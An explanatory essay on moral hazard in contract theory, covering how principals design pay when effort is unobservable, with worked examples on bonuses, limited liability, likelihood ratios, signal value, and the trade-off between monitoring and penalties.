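# Moral hazard with imperfectly observed effort: designing rewards when individual contributions cannot be verified

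## Hidden effort, verifiable records and the first-best benchmark

Moral hazard arises when one person pays another for effort or care but cannot check whether they provided it. Employers face it with staff who work out of sight, and insurers face it with policyholders who can choose how careful to be with fire. Payment must then depend on something else, such as sales or a year without a claim, which luck also affects. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how agreements shape behaviour, offers a way to work out which payment rule does best under this constraint and how much is lost compared with a world in which effort can be observed.

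Kenneth Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) uses sharecropping as one of its examples. A landlord lets a field to a tenant farmer and cannot watch the tenant all season. If the landlord pays a straight wage, the tenant earns the same for careful weeding as for none. If the landlord charges a fixed rent and lets the tenant keep the crop, the tenant has a strong incentive to work, but a poor tenant then bears all the risk from weather and prices. Splitting the crop is a compromise. The problem arises because the landlord does not see the work and the harvest depends only partly on it, and both conditions are needed. If the harvest depended on work alone, the landlord could infer the tenant's effort from the size of the crop.

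The problem is much older than its formal theory. Adam Smith argued in the eighteenth century that sharecropping gave tenants too little reason to improve the land, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes in its *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016). The phrase "moral hazard" comes from insurance, where fire cover can make owners less careful and even tempt them to arson. In *From neoclassical theory to mainstream modeling*, a history of how economists adopted the phrase, it first appears as a side issue in Arrow's 1963 article on medical care. Between 1969 and 1973, Robert Wilson, Stephen Ross and others wrote formal models, mostly of special cases in which hidden effort does no damage. James Mirrlees obtained more general results in the mid-1970s, and Bengt Holmström gave the theory its lasting form in 1979. Mirrlees shared the Nobel prize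 in economics in 1996, and Holmström shared it in 2016 with Oliver Hart, who had worked on contracts that cannot specify everything in advance.

### What the payer cannot see and what a court cannot see

Economists call the party who wants the work done and pays for it the principal, and the party who does the work and chooses how much effort to make the agent. *The Theory of Incentives I*, a textbook draft by Laffont and Martimort (2001), distinguishes three ways in which information can fail between them.

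The tenant's case is one of hidden action, in which the agent does something, or neglects to, and the principal does not see it. With hidden information, the agent knows a fact that the principal doesn't. For example, some buyers of life insurance know that they are likely to die young, and if all buyers are charged the same rate, they will buy more cover than the others. Hidden information can cause trouble even when the principal sees everything the agent does. A patient may see exactly what a surgeon does and still not know whether the operation was necessary.

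The remaining failure is nonverifiability, where principal and agent both know afterwards what happened but no outsider does. A homeowner may have watched the decorator skip the undercoat, but a judge hears only two people contradicting each other. *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole, 1993) calls a fact verifiable when the parties can write an enforceable contract on it. Effort can be unverifiable even if the principal sees it, because the parties may be unable to describe the right action in advance or to prove afterwards which action the agent took. As long as payment has to rest on evidence that a court would accept, unseen effort and unprovable effort leave the principal in the same position. The two cases differ only if someone finds a way to draw out what both parties know, a possibility that Laffont and Martimort cover in a separate chapter.

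The principal does have a signal, meaning any record whose probabilities change with the agent's effort. Harvests, spot checks and customer complaints are all signals. The colour of the tenant's hat is verifiable but does not depend on how much the tenant weeds, so it is not a signal.

### The order of moves

In the standard model, the principal offers the agent a mechanism, the rules that will turn recorded evidence into payments, on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. If the agent accepts, they choose how much effort to make, effort and chance together produce the record, and the principal pays what the rules prescribe. To exclude hidden information, Holmström (2016) assumes in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that both sides know each other's preferences and hold the same beliefs about how effort affects results.

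A principal who knows all this can predict what the agent will do under any given mechanism. If she has designed it well, she is sure that the agent worked and attributes a bad record to bad luck, but she must still reduce his pay. Stole points out that once the agent has made the effort, and before the result is known, a risk-averse agent and the principal would both gain by replacing the original terms with a flat wage. But an agent who expects this has no reason to work, so the principal must be able to commit to the original terms.

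### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a job requires effort that costs the agent the equivalent of 10 in money. Shirking costs nothing, and the agent's next best option is worth nothing. Afterwards, a record shows "pass" with probability 0.9 if the agent worked and 0.5 if the agent shirked, and "fail" otherwise. For now, the agent is risk-neutral, caring only about average pay.

If effort were verifiable, the principal could promise 10 for working and nothing for shirking. The agent would accept and work, and the job would cost the principal 10. This outcome is called the first-best, and it is the benchmark for every other scheme.

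Now let payment depend on the record alone. The principal offers base pay F whatever happens and a bonus B for a pass. Two conditions have to hold:

- The incentive constraint: the agent does at least as well by working as by shirking. Working yields F + 0.9B − 10 and shirking yields F + 0.5B, so 0.4B must be at least 10, and B at least 25.
- The participation constraint: the agent does at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it. Here F + 0.9B − 10 must be at least zero.

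Base pay cancels out of the incentive constraint, since the agent collects it either way. Only the gap between the two payments motivates, and the gap has to be 25 for a job that costs 10 because effort moves the chance of a pass by only 0.4. (At exactly 25 the agent is indifferent. The usual convention is that he then works, and a penny more would make sure of it.)

How much this costs the principal depends on how low F can go. Suppose the agent has no savings and the law forbids fines, so no payment can fall below zero, a constraint economists call limited liability. The best the principal can do is F = 0 and B = 25, which gives expected pay of 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. After subtracting 10 for effort, the agent keeps 12.5 on average. This surplus is called rent, meaning expected pay above what the agent would need to accept the job. It equals 12.5 because an agent who shirks under this contract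 still passes half the time and collects 12.5 on average, and the principal has to make working at least as attractive.

If the agent can pay in advance, the rent disappears. The principal charges 12.5 for the job and leaves the bonus at 25. The agent gains 12.5 after a pass and loses 12.5 after a fail, so expected pay is 0.9 × 12.5 − 0.1 × 12.5 = 10. The incentive constraint still holds, because the charge does not depend on the record. So hidden effort by itself need not cost the principal anything. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls the general version a franchise contract, in which the agent pays a fixed fee and keeps everything the work brings in. The landlord's fixed rent has the same form.

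The second-best is the best outcome possible when payment can depend only on signals. In this example, it equals the first-best if the agent can pay up front and is worse if he cannot.

### What keeps the principal from the first-best

Limited liability is the obstacle in the example as it stands. Sappington, in *Limited Liability Contracts*, showed that a cap on penalties changes the principal's best contract even when the agent is indifferent to risk. The rent is only a transfer from principal to agent if the work still gets done, and the principal may decide not to pay for it. Suppose that the pass is itself the product, worth 50 to her, and that without a bonus the agent will turn up and shirk for free. Working raises the expected product from 25 to 45 and costs the agent 10 in effort, so the first-best surplus is 35. But the principal would have to pay 22.5 to gain 20, so she lets the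 agent shirk, and the surplus is 25.

This kind of waste has a limit. Balmaceda, Balceiro and Correa proved in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* that the worst-case ratio of first-best surplus to actual surplus equals the number of effort levels open to the agent, provided that better results are always stronger evidence of effort. If the agent can only work or shirk, first-best surplus is therefore at most twice actual surplus. In the example, it is 1.4 times actual surplus.

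Early theorists focused most on the obstacle of risk aversion. A risk-averse agent will give up some average pay for certainty, so a contract that leaves him either 12.5 ahead or 12.5 behind, and 10 ahead on average, is unattractive to him. The principal has to compensate him for the risk or weaken the incentive. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) works through the case of a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine will run before it breaks down. If the principal could see the effort, she would pay a flat amount. When she can see only the running time, the best contract pays more the longer the machine runs. Even so, the repairman makes half the first-best effort, and a weighted sum of the two parties' welfare falls from 12/16 to 9/16. Holmström proves that some such loss is unavoidable under fairly general conditions.

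The exceptions arise when a bad result rules out, or nearly rules out, that the agent worked. Suppose a working agent never fails, while a shirker fails half the time. The principal can then pay 10 for a pass and fine the agent 10 for a fail. An agent who works never pays the fine, so he bears no risk, and the job costs 10 however cautious he is. Mirrlees found that the principal can come close to this even when a working agent could get any result, provided that very bad results are far more likely after shirking, as with normally distributed errors. She pays a flat wage and threatens a drastic punishment for only the worst results. By making the punishment harsher and rarer, she can get as close to the first-best as she likes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences remarks that legal contracts in modern societies do not look quite like this. Both schemes also need fines. If pay cannot fall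 below zero, the principal in the first example must offer a bonus of 10/0.5 = 20 for a pass, twice the first-best cost.

Budget balance, the requirement that members' pay add up to exactly what the group produces, weakens incentives in partnerships and worker-owned firms. Each member bears the whole cost of his effort but shares the proceeds with everyone else, so effort is generally too low. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account, *Contract Theory* (2016), an outside owner can strengthen incentives because the members' pay no longer has to add up to what they bring in.

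The remaining obstacle is the cost of monitoring, meaning the resources spent to obtain or process signals of effort. Complete monitoring would restore the first-best, but Holmström's 1979 article treats it as generally impossible or prohibitively expensive. Partial monitoring is often affordable, and its value depends on which other obstacles are present. Suppose the principal could buy a closer inspection that a shirker would pass with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. The necessary bonus falls to 10/0.8 = 12.5 and expected pay to 11.25. With a payment floor of zero, the inspection is worth up to 11.25 per job to the principal. If the agent is risk-neutral and can pay in advance, the inspection is worth nothing, because the job already costs the principal only 10 without it.

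Arrow doubted how much of actual practice this sort of calculation explains. Contracts with many conditions take time and money to write, understand and check, which favours simple ones, and the coinsurance terms in health policies are much simpler than the theory could account for. Doctors fit the model of the unmonitored agent almost perfectly, yet their fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. Arrow attributed much of their diligence to professional ethics learned in training, backed by formal punishment and reputation.

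## Finding the cheapest payment for a given signal

Most signals have more than two possible results, so the principal can choose among many payment rules that would make the agent work. Some cost more because they expose the agent to more risk or leave him more rent. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) gives the standard method for finding the cheapest.

### Cost first, effort second

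For each effort level open to the agent, the principal finds the cheapest contract under which he would choose that level. She then chooses the level with the largest difference between the expected value of the work and the cost of inducing that effort.

Finding the cheapest contract is the harder step, because a risk-averse agent's utility is a curved function of money. Stole explains that Hart and Grossman get round this by treating the agent's utility after each result as the unknown, then working out how much money delivers it. Each constraint is then a weighted sum of the unknowns, and each further unit of utility takes more money than the last. These properties make the problem a convex programme, in which any contract that no small change can improve is also the cheapest overall. The method requires that effort leave the agent's attitude to gambles over money unchanged.

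Some effort levels cannot be induced at any price. If every result is exactly as likely after shirking as after working, no payment rule will persuade the agent to work. A flat wage is enough to induce the lowest effort level.

The agent again passes with probability 0.9 if he works and 0.5 if he shirks, but he is now risk-averse and gets utility √w from pay of w. Effort lowers his utility by c, his next best option gives him zero utility, and pay cannot fall below zero. If effort were verifiable, the principal would pay c² for it, since √(c²) = c. When she can see only whether he passes, she pays nothing after a fail, because paying for a fail would make shirking more attractive. The bonus B after a pass must satisfy 0.9√B − c ≥ 0.5√B. The smallest such bonus has √B = 2.5c, so B = 6.25c² and expected pay is 0.9 × 6.25c² = 5.625c².

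If c² is 10, the job costs the principal 56.25 on average, compared with 22.5 for a risk-neutral agent with the same floor. The contract gives the agent an expected utility of 2.25c from pay, which would cost 5.0625c² to provide with certainty, so only the remaining 0.5625c² of the cost compensates him for risk. The rest of the excess over c² arises because the floor forces the principal to give him more utility than he needs to take the job. If his next best option were worth 1.25c or more, the floor would no longer bind, and hidden effort would add just 0.5625c² to the cost.

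In the second step, the principal may then decide that inducing work costs too much. Suppose that c² is 10, a pass is worth V to the principal, and the agent will turn up and shirk for free. Working raises the expected product by 0.4V, so if work were verifiable, the principal would pay for it once V exceeded 25. When work can't be verified, V has to exceed 56.25 with a risk-neutral agent and a payment floor of zero, and about 141 with the risk-averse agent. With the risk-averse agent, the principal therefore gives up work that the first-best would include whenever V is between 25 and about 141.

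### Why pay follows the evidence

When there are many results, the principal needs a rule for how much to pay after each. Let f be the probability of a particular result if the agent works, and g its probability if he shirks. Suppose she raises the agent's utility slightly after that result. Three things happen:

- Her expected cost rises by f/u′(w) per unit of utility. Here u′(w) is the extra utility that the agent gets from a little more money when he already has w, so 1/u′(w) is the money needed to give him one more unit.
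- The job becomes more attractive by f, which loosens the participation constraint. Call the value of this to the principal λ per unit.
- Working becomes more attractive relative to shirking by f − g, which loosens the incentive constraint. Call the value of this μ per unit.

At the cheapest contract, the cost of the change must equal its benefit, or the principal could save money by making the change or its opposite. So f/u′(w) = λf + μ(f − g), and dividing by f gives

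1/u′(w) = λ + μ(1 − g/f).

The fraction g/f is the likelihood ratio. If the agent can vary effort continuously, the same argument applies to a small change in effort, and the formula becomes

1/u′(w) = λ + μ·(f_a/f),

where f_a/f is the proportional change in the probability of the result when effort rises slightly. This is the form in Holmström's 1979 article, which built on Mirrlees's work, for a principal who is herself risk-neutral.

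For a risk-averse agent, 1/u′(w) rises with pay, so a higher right-hand side means a higher payment. λ sets the general level of pay and is higher when the agent has better alternatives. μ sets how strongly pay responds to evidence about effort. If μ were zero, pay would be flat, which is the best way to share risk but gives the agent no reason to work. Holmström proved that μ is positive whenever the principal wants costly effort. Pay is then above the level set by λ after results that are more likely when the agent works, and below it after results that are more likely when the agent shirks.

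In the pass–fail example, the agent is more than willing to take the job, so λ is zero. Solving for the bonus gives μ = 11.25c. After a pass, the right-hand side is 11.25c × (1 − 5/9) = 5c. Setting 2√w equal to 5c gives pay of 6.25c². After a fail, the right-hand side is −45c. No payment can satisfy the condition because 2√w cannot be negative, so the principal pays the minimum.

Output affects the right-hand side only through the likelihood ratio, so higher output can lead to lower pay, as in an example from Stole with three output levels. We calculated the pay in the last row ourselves, for an agent with utility √w, an effort cost of 1 and a next best option worth 2 in utility.

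| | Low output | Middle output | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the agent works | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability if the agent shirks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.25 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Cheapest pay | 7.8 | 0.3 | 13.3 |

The agent gets almost nothing for middle output, because it is four times as likely after shirking as after working. Low output is nearly as likely after working as after shirking, so he loses little for it. Expected pay is 9.8, compared with 9 if effort were verifiable. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström explains why such patterns might arise. If business is sometimes good and sometimes bad, a fairly high result may show that times were good and that the agent shirked.

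Under this schedule, an agent who can destroy output would burn part of a middling harvest to collect 7.8 instead of 0.3, so the principal has to choose among rules under which pay never falls as output rises. With two effort levels, the cheapest contract already meets this condition if higher output is always stronger evidence of effort (the monotone likelihood ratio property). With more levels, the property is not enough, because the formula then has a separate term for each alternative that tempts the agent. Stole adds that if many agents can pass output among themselves, pay must be linear in output, whether or not the property holds.

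Holmström points out that the principal pays the agent as if she were a statistician inferring his effort from the record, although in the model she already knows it. In *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026) made this connection exact for an agent who runs a system such as a power generator and whose principal sees only noisy measurements of it. With two effort levels and two pay levels, they proved that the best contract gives the higher payment when a likelihood ratio test favours effort. Statisticians use the same test because no other test detects more true cases at a given rate of false positives.

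### When an extra signal is worth using

Suppose the principal already bases pay on one record and could also use another signal, such as a supervisor's impression. Holmström showed in 1979 that the additional signal allows a better contract if and only if it carries information about effort beyond what the existing record contains. This result, now known as the informativeness principle, holds even when the signal is very noisy and the agent is risk-averse. Steven Shavell independently proved part of the same result.

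The first half of the proof covers a new signal that adds nothing, meaning that, given the existing record, the signal's probabilities are the same whether or not the agent worked. If pay varies with the signal anyway, then for each result in the existing record the principal can replace the varying payments with a single payment that gives the agent the same expected utility. His incentives do not change, and she saves money because she no longer has to compensate him for pointless risk. Adding a pure lottery to his pay is a bad idea for the same reason.

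Now suppose that the signal does add information about effort. Under the best contract that ignores the signal, pay depends only on the result. After some result, the principal can instead raise pay slightly when the signal is favourable and cut it slightly when it is unfavourable, keeping the agent's expected utility the same. Because pay did not vary with the signal before, a small change adds almost nothing to the cost of compensating the agent for risk, while the improvement in incentives is proportional to the size of the change. A small enough change therefore always helps.

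A weak signal can be worth using. If the agent in the pass–fail example has a next best option good enough that the floor never binds, hidden effort adds 0.5625c² to the cost. Suppose a supervisor also glances at the work and, independently of the record, forms a good impression with probability 0.6 if the agent worked and 0.5 if he shirked. If pay depended only on this impression, hidden effort would add 24c². Using the impression with the record lowers the added cost by 6 per cent, from 0.5625c² to about 0.528c².

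The principle also implies that payment should not depend on a measure that adds no information about effort. In Holmström's insurance example, a householder's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglars take. Once the insurer knows a break-in happened, the size of the loss adds no information about precautions. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and pay everything above it.

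Signals about luck are also useful in setting pay, even though the agent has no control over luck. Holmström extends his example of the repairman to a machine that can also break down because of a part outside the repairman's care. If the principal can find out which part failed, the best contract pays him more for the same running time when the fault was not his. She pays him as though the machine had kept running for the average time until a fault of his own would have stopped it. Other workers' results can also help separate luck from effort, since they show whether conditions were hard for everyone.

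But the principle holds only under certain assumptions. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that observing effort brings no gain when the agent is risk-neutral, as when he pays for the job in advance. A pay floor can also make an informative signal useless. In the pass–fail example with a poor outside option, the agent already gets nothing after a fail, so investigating failed work helps only if it can produce a finding that is more likely after working than after shirking. Gjesdal (1982) showed that if effort changes the agent's attitude to risk, even pure noise can lower the principal's costs.

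Holmström's article gives another exception. An informative signal may not help if the principal has restricted herself in advance to a simple kind of contract, such as pay that is a linear function of the signals. For example, a careful machinist might make parts of the same average width as a careless one, but with less variation. Pay that is linear in width cannot reward care, because both workers would earn the same on average. To reward it, the principal would have to pay less for parts that are too wide or too narrow.

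There are still good reasons to use straight-line pay. A salesperson with a monthly target has little reason to try once the target is met or out of reach, and may shift sales into the next month. With a constant commission, the next sale is always worth the same. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that straight-line pay is optimal in a model where the agent can watch his progress and adjust his effort as he goes. In the simplest version, the best commission rate is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r measures risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. Less noise allows a higher commission rate, so a signal that helps filter out luck is still useful under straight-line pay, although one that reveals effort only through how much it varies is not.

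Holmström also warns against applying the principle when the agent has several things to decide. Removing the effect of oil prices from an oil executive's pay ties it more closely to effort but distorts investment decisions.

### Which of two signals is better?

The informativeness principle compares a record with the same record plus additional information. But the principal often has to choose between two different records. Good records cost money, so she needs to know how much each is worth.

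The oldest ranking of records comes from the statistician David Blackwell. He ranks one record above another if someone who knows nothing about the agent's effort could produce the second from the first by adding random errors. For example, a clerk who sometimes copies down the wrong grade produces a worse record. Anyone with the better record could simulate the worse one, so the better record is at least as useful for every purpose, including paying agents. But most pairs of records cannot be ranked this way, and in 1979 Holmström suspected that no more general ranking was possible.

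Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, found a way to compare records that applies more widely. If the agent works, the average likelihood ratio is 1 for every record, so records can differ only in how the ratio is spread around 1. Kim proved that one record is better than another if its distribution of likelihood ratios is a mean-preserving spread of the other's, meaning that it can be obtained from the other by moving probability outwards while keeping the average fixed. The result holds under quite general assumptions about the agent's utility.

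This is easy to see for an agent with utility √w and a floor that never binds, because the extra cost of hidden effort is exactly c² divided by the variance of the likelihood ratio. The variance is 16/9 for the pass–fail record, which gives the 0.5625c² above, and 1.245 for the record with three output levels, which gives the extra 0.8. The clerk's errors average together results with different likelihood ratios, which reduces the variance and raises the cost.

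*Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* reports that Kim's ranking can rarely compare two auditing policies, and offers an extension that often can if the agent's utility function meets a further condition.

Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, asked exactly when one record is cheaper than another for every possible job and agent. An example shows why this is hard to answer. A project ends in one of two ways, "left" or "right". The worker can raise the chance of "right" to any level a at a cost of a², and the firm wants him to raise it to 1. The firm cannot see how the project ended, but it can use one of three records of the outcome. The table gives the expected pay needed under each when pay cannot be negative.

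| Report | Risk-neutral worker | Worker with utility √w |
|---|---|---|
| Always names an outcome, correct 70% of the time | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Blank half the time, otherwise correct 80% of the time | 2.67 | 17.8 |
| Same, but with a hint that is correct 60% of the time in place of the blank | 2.67 | 15.5 |

The firm pays a risk-neutral worker a bonus only when the strongest evidence of effort appears. The often-blank report is cheaper for the firm than the one that always names an outcome, because it requires a bonus of 6.67 paid 40 per cent of the time, an average of 2.67, while the other requires a bonus of 5 paid 70 per cent of the time, an average of 3.50. A risk-averse worker needs much larger bonuses, 44.4 and 25 respectively, and the often-blank report then costs slightly more on average, 17.8 against 17.5. The hint is useless to the firm when the worker is risk-neutral, but with a risk-averse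 worker the firm can use it to make a small additional payment that reduces the worker's risk.

Xia's general answer compares reports by the range of incentives each makes possible. Every payment rule with payments between zero and some cap gives the agent an expected utility under each possible outcome of the project. Together these combinations of utilities form a geometric shape called a zonotope. If one report's zonotope contains the other's, that report is at least as cheap for every agent and every job. If neither contains the other, each report is strictly cheaper for some job. This settles a question Holmström described as open in 1982, whether Blackwell's ranking is the only one that works for all incentive problems. It is the only one when the project has two possible outcomes or when the better report has no redundant results. In other cases Xia's ranking can order pairs that Blackwell's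 cannot. Xia's ranking is still incomplete, and it does not order the first two reports in the table. For such a pair, the principal has to work out the cheapest contract under each report for her particular agent.

### Checking only small changes in effort

An agent who can choose any level of effort can deviate from the intended level in infinitely many ways, and the contract has to deter all of them. The usual shortcut, called the first-order approach, checks only that he gains nothing from working slightly more or less. Holmström's formula with f_a/f relies on this shortcut. He admits in a footnote to his article that he could not show when it was justified, and Mirrlees had already found that in general it is not.

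The shortcut of checking only small changes in effort can fail in a variation on the pass–fail job. Suppose a risk-neutral agent chooses effort e between 0 and 1 at a cost of 10e, passes with probability 0.5 + 0.4e², and receives a bonus B if he passes. Each additional unit of effort then raises the chance of a pass by more than the one before. At full effort, a small reduction saves the agent 10 per unit and loses him 0.8B in expected bonus, so a bonus of 12.5 makes him indifferent to small changes. But with that bonus, he gets 0.9 × 12.5 − 10 = 1.25 from working fully and 6.25 from doing nothing, and full effort is in fact his worst choice. The bonus needed is 25, as before.

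Hart and Grossman's method avoids the mistake by imposing every constraint. William Rogerson showed in 1985 that the shortcut is safe if higher output is always stronger evidence of effort and extra effort improves the distribution of results at a diminishing rate. Few familiar distributions meet both conditions, and the normal distribution does not. Ian Jewitt's 1988 conditions cover more cases but do not allow for a floor on pay.

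Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, proved that with a floor on pay the shortcut is still valid if the agent's outside option is good enough. When the agent has poor alternatives, the principal offers a harsh contract that pays nothing until output is quite high, and he may prefer to give up. When his alternatives are better, she has to pay him over a wider range of output, which makes giving up less attractive than working. In their main example, output has a standard deviation of $50,000, and the agent has $50,000 of his own and a logarithmic utility function. The shortcut fails when his alternative is worth −$1,000 and works for every positive value that they plot.

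The theorem covers many common distributions, including the normal, Poisson and binomial, and several kinds of risk-averse agent, including those with square-root utility and some initial wealth. It concerns the cheapest way to induce a given level of effort, and it doesn't specify how good the agent's outside option must be. To find out, Azevedo and Wolff ran 25 numerical examples in which the principal also chose the effort level. Except in examples with the fat-tailed Student's t distribution, which the theorem doesn't cover, the shortcut worked for almost all plausible outside options. The failures occurred at or near the point where the agent's alternatives are so poor that the contract gives him more than he needs to accept it. A principal who pays rent because of a floor, as in the pass–fail example, may be in that position and should check for large deviations.

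Azevedo and Wolff's algorithm checks the shortcut quickly. It computes the shortcut's contract, looks for any effort level the agent would prefer to the intended one, adds a constraint to rule it out, and repeats. In their tests, this took 3 to 14 milliseconds, compared with about 240 milliseconds for imposing all the constraints from the start on a grid of about 200 effort levels and 200 results.

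## Deciding how often and how closely to monitor

The previous section took the record as given and covered how best to base pay on it. Often the principal must first pay to get that record, by sending an inspector or having someone reread the work. More evidence lets her offer weaker incentives, so she has to decide how to divide her spending between checks and pay.

### Trading checks against pay

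In this illustration, effort again costs a risk-neutral agent 10, and pay cannot fall below zero. A check costs the principal 40 and always detects shirking, and without one she learns nothing about the work. She announces that she will check a random share q of jobs and pay a wage w for each job unless a check shows that the agent shirked. An agent who works gets w − 10, and one who shirks gets (1 − q)w on average. The principal must therefore set w to at least 10/q to induce work, so halving the share of jobs she checks doubles the wage she has to pay.

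With an effort cost of c and a check cost of m, her total cost per job is c/q + mq. Checking slightly more often saves c/q² in wages and costs m, and the two balance at q = √(c/m). Here q is 0.5, the wage is 20, and each job costs her 40 on average, half in wages and half in checks. The first-best cost is 10. Of the other 30, the agent receives 10 as rent, while the 20 for checks is lost to both of them. (If a check cost less than the effort, the formula would give a q above 1, and she would check every job and pay just 10.)

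For a given job, checks and pay are substitutes. If the price of a check rises from 40 to 160, the share of jobs she checks, q, falls to 0.25 and the wage rises to 40. But a harder job raises both q and the wage. If effort costs 22.5 and a check costs 40, she checks three jobs in four and pays 30.

### Rare checks and severe penalties

Suppose the principal can also fine a shirker 90. With a wage of 10, a shirker loses 100 if caught, so the principal needs to check only one job in ten. The total cost falls to 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 14. With a fine of 990, checking one job in a hundred is enough, and the total cost is 10.4.

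In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker applied this reasoning to law enforcement. Catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, while a fine only moves money. If offenders are risk-neutral, a lower chance of conviction with a proportionally larger fine deters them equally well and costs the state less. The state should therefore push the probability of conviction towards zero and raise the fine to match. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, add that the fine should equal the offender's entire wealth, because the state could raise any lower fine, cut enforcement and leave deterrence unchanged. Mirrlees's contract, which threatens drastic punishment for only the worst results, uses the same idea with output in place of an inspection.

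Real penalties are usually much milder. In 1995, US tax authorities audited 1.7 per cent of individual returns, and the usual civil penalty was 20 per cent of the underpayment. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that someone who underpaid by a dollar could expect to pay back about two cents, and they conclude that many fines should be higher. But there are good reasons for moderate penalties, and most apply to pay as well as to crime.

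The most obvious limit on fines is that they cannot exceed what the agent owns. *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes an executive with the same odds of success as the agent in the first pass–fail example and a next best option worth 5. One contract that would leave him no rent takes 345 from him after a bad result, but he has nothing, so the corporation has to leave him a rent, as in that example. Rasmusen remarks that this may be a reason to prefer hiring rich people. Contractors can sometimes borrow the necessary wealth by buying a performance bond from a surety company, which typically covers 5 to 20 times a contractor's net worth for 0.6 per cent of the bond a year. The builders of San Francisco's BART subway had to post bonds of 100 per cent.

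Checks can also be wrong. Suppose one in twenty checks on an agent who worked wrongly shows shirking. With the fine of 90, about one honest job in 190 ends in a loss of 100. With the fine of 990, about one in 1,900 ends in a loss of 1,000. A risk-neutral agent would accept either risk for a wage increase of about 0.53, which the principal would get back in fines. A risk-averse agent would want a larger increase for the second risk than for the first.

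Polinsky and Shavell explain that raising a fine deters risk-averse people so strongly that the state can cut the chance of detection by a larger proportion, which reduces the average revenue from fines. The lost revenue measures how much people dislike the extra risk. If it exceeds the saving on enforcement, a smaller fine with more checks is better. A rule that penalises only misconduct avoids this problem if enforcement is perfect, because people who comply never pay, but the problem returns when mistakes occur.

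Polinsky and Shavell cite work suggesting that severe penalties also make juries less likely to convict and lead offenders to try harder to hide. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher sentence. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk, so very rare, very harsh punishment is no longer the cheapest policy.

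If every lapse brings the maximum penalty, an agent who has already made one has no reason to avoid a worse one. A night guard who faces the same penalty for arriving ten minutes late as for missing the whole shift may as well stay at home once he knows he will be late. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. Preserving it means keeping the heaviest penalties for the worst conduct.

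### Dismissal as the penalty

Most employers cannot fine their staff, and the worst they can do is dismiss them. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked when this threat works. A worker who can immediately find an equally good job loses nothing by being fired, so the job has to be worth more to him than being unemployed. In their model, shirking saves the worker effort worth e in each period, and the employer catches a shirker with probability q per period. To deter shirking, the worker's expected lifetime gain from having the job rather than being unemployed must be at least e/q. The wage in the first illustration was also e/q, but here a worker who is caught loses the future value of the job instead of one payment.

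Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the others. When they all do this, the advantage disappears, but labour has become more expensive and firms hire fewer people. The resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly. If there are no unemployment benefits, the lowest wage that prevents shirking is

w = e + (e/q)(b/u + r),

where b is the rate at which workers lose their jobs for other reasons, u is the unemployment rate and r is the rate at which workers discount the future.

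Suppose effort costs 10 a month, the chance of catching a shirker is 0.2 a month, b is 0.02 and r is 0.01. The required wage is 20.5 when unemployment is 10 per cent and 30.5 when it is 5 per cent, and it rises without limit as unemployment approaches zero. At 10 per cent unemployment, doubling the chance of detection to 0.4 lowers the required wage to 15.25, so an employer can again choose between paying more and monitoring more.

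Shapiro and Stiglitz found that firms generally don't choose the mix of wages and monitoring that is best for the economy. When output is proportional to labour, they monitor too much and employ too many people. Hiring another worker shortens spells of unemployment, which makes dismissal less of a threat at other firms, and the hiring firm has no reason to take this into account. Taxing monitoring and returning the proceeds to firms would raise welfare.

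A worker could in principle get a well-paid job by posting a bond that he would lose if caught shirking. Many workers could not afford this, but Shapiro and Stiglitz consider it a more fundamental problem that the firm would gain by falsely accusing an honest worker of shirking, and outsiders could not easily tell who was right. Pay that rises with seniority has the same problem, because the worker in effect lends the firm part of his early earnings and the firm is tempted to fire him just before it has to repay them. Reputation restrains the firm only partly, since applicants may not know about past dismissals or whether they were fair. In several stylised cases without explicit bonds, Akerlof and Katz found that paying a wage premium costs the firm less than accepting shirking early in the contract.

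### Rare checks with large rewards

In the first illustration, the principal pays every agent except the shirkers she catches, including those she never checked. She could instead pay only when a check shows that the agent worked. The reward then has to be 10/q, but she pays it with probability q, so expected pay is 10 however rarely she checks. With one check in a hundred, the reward is 1,000 and the total cost is 10.4, the same as with a fine of 990, but the agent doesn't need savings to pay a fine.

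Risk aversion makes it expensive to pay an agent only when a check confirms that he worked. Suppose the agent gets utility √w from pay w, and the principal could buy his work for 10 if it were verifiable. If she checks each job with probability q, at 40 per check, the reward has to be 10/q². She pays 10/q on average, so her total cost per job is 10/q + 40q. This is lowest when she checks half the jobs, which brings the total to 40.

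Real checks rarely consist of a single conclusive test. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) study a principal who can buy small, independent signals one after another at a constant price and stop whenever she likes. In their model, she pays for the time she spends watching a noisy meter that rises at an average rate equal to the agent's effort. The agent's score is the meter's reading minus its average reading at the intended effort.

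If the agent is sufficiently risk-averse, the best rule has two thresholds. The principal watches until the score reaches either a fixed negative number or a fixed positive one. She pays a base wage in the first case and the base wage plus a bonus in the second, which makes this a binary contract, meaning one with only two pay levels. Georgiadis and Szentes prove that watching longer is worthwhile whenever the score is between the thresholds, and not beyond them, so she does not stop at a middling score and pay a middling wage.

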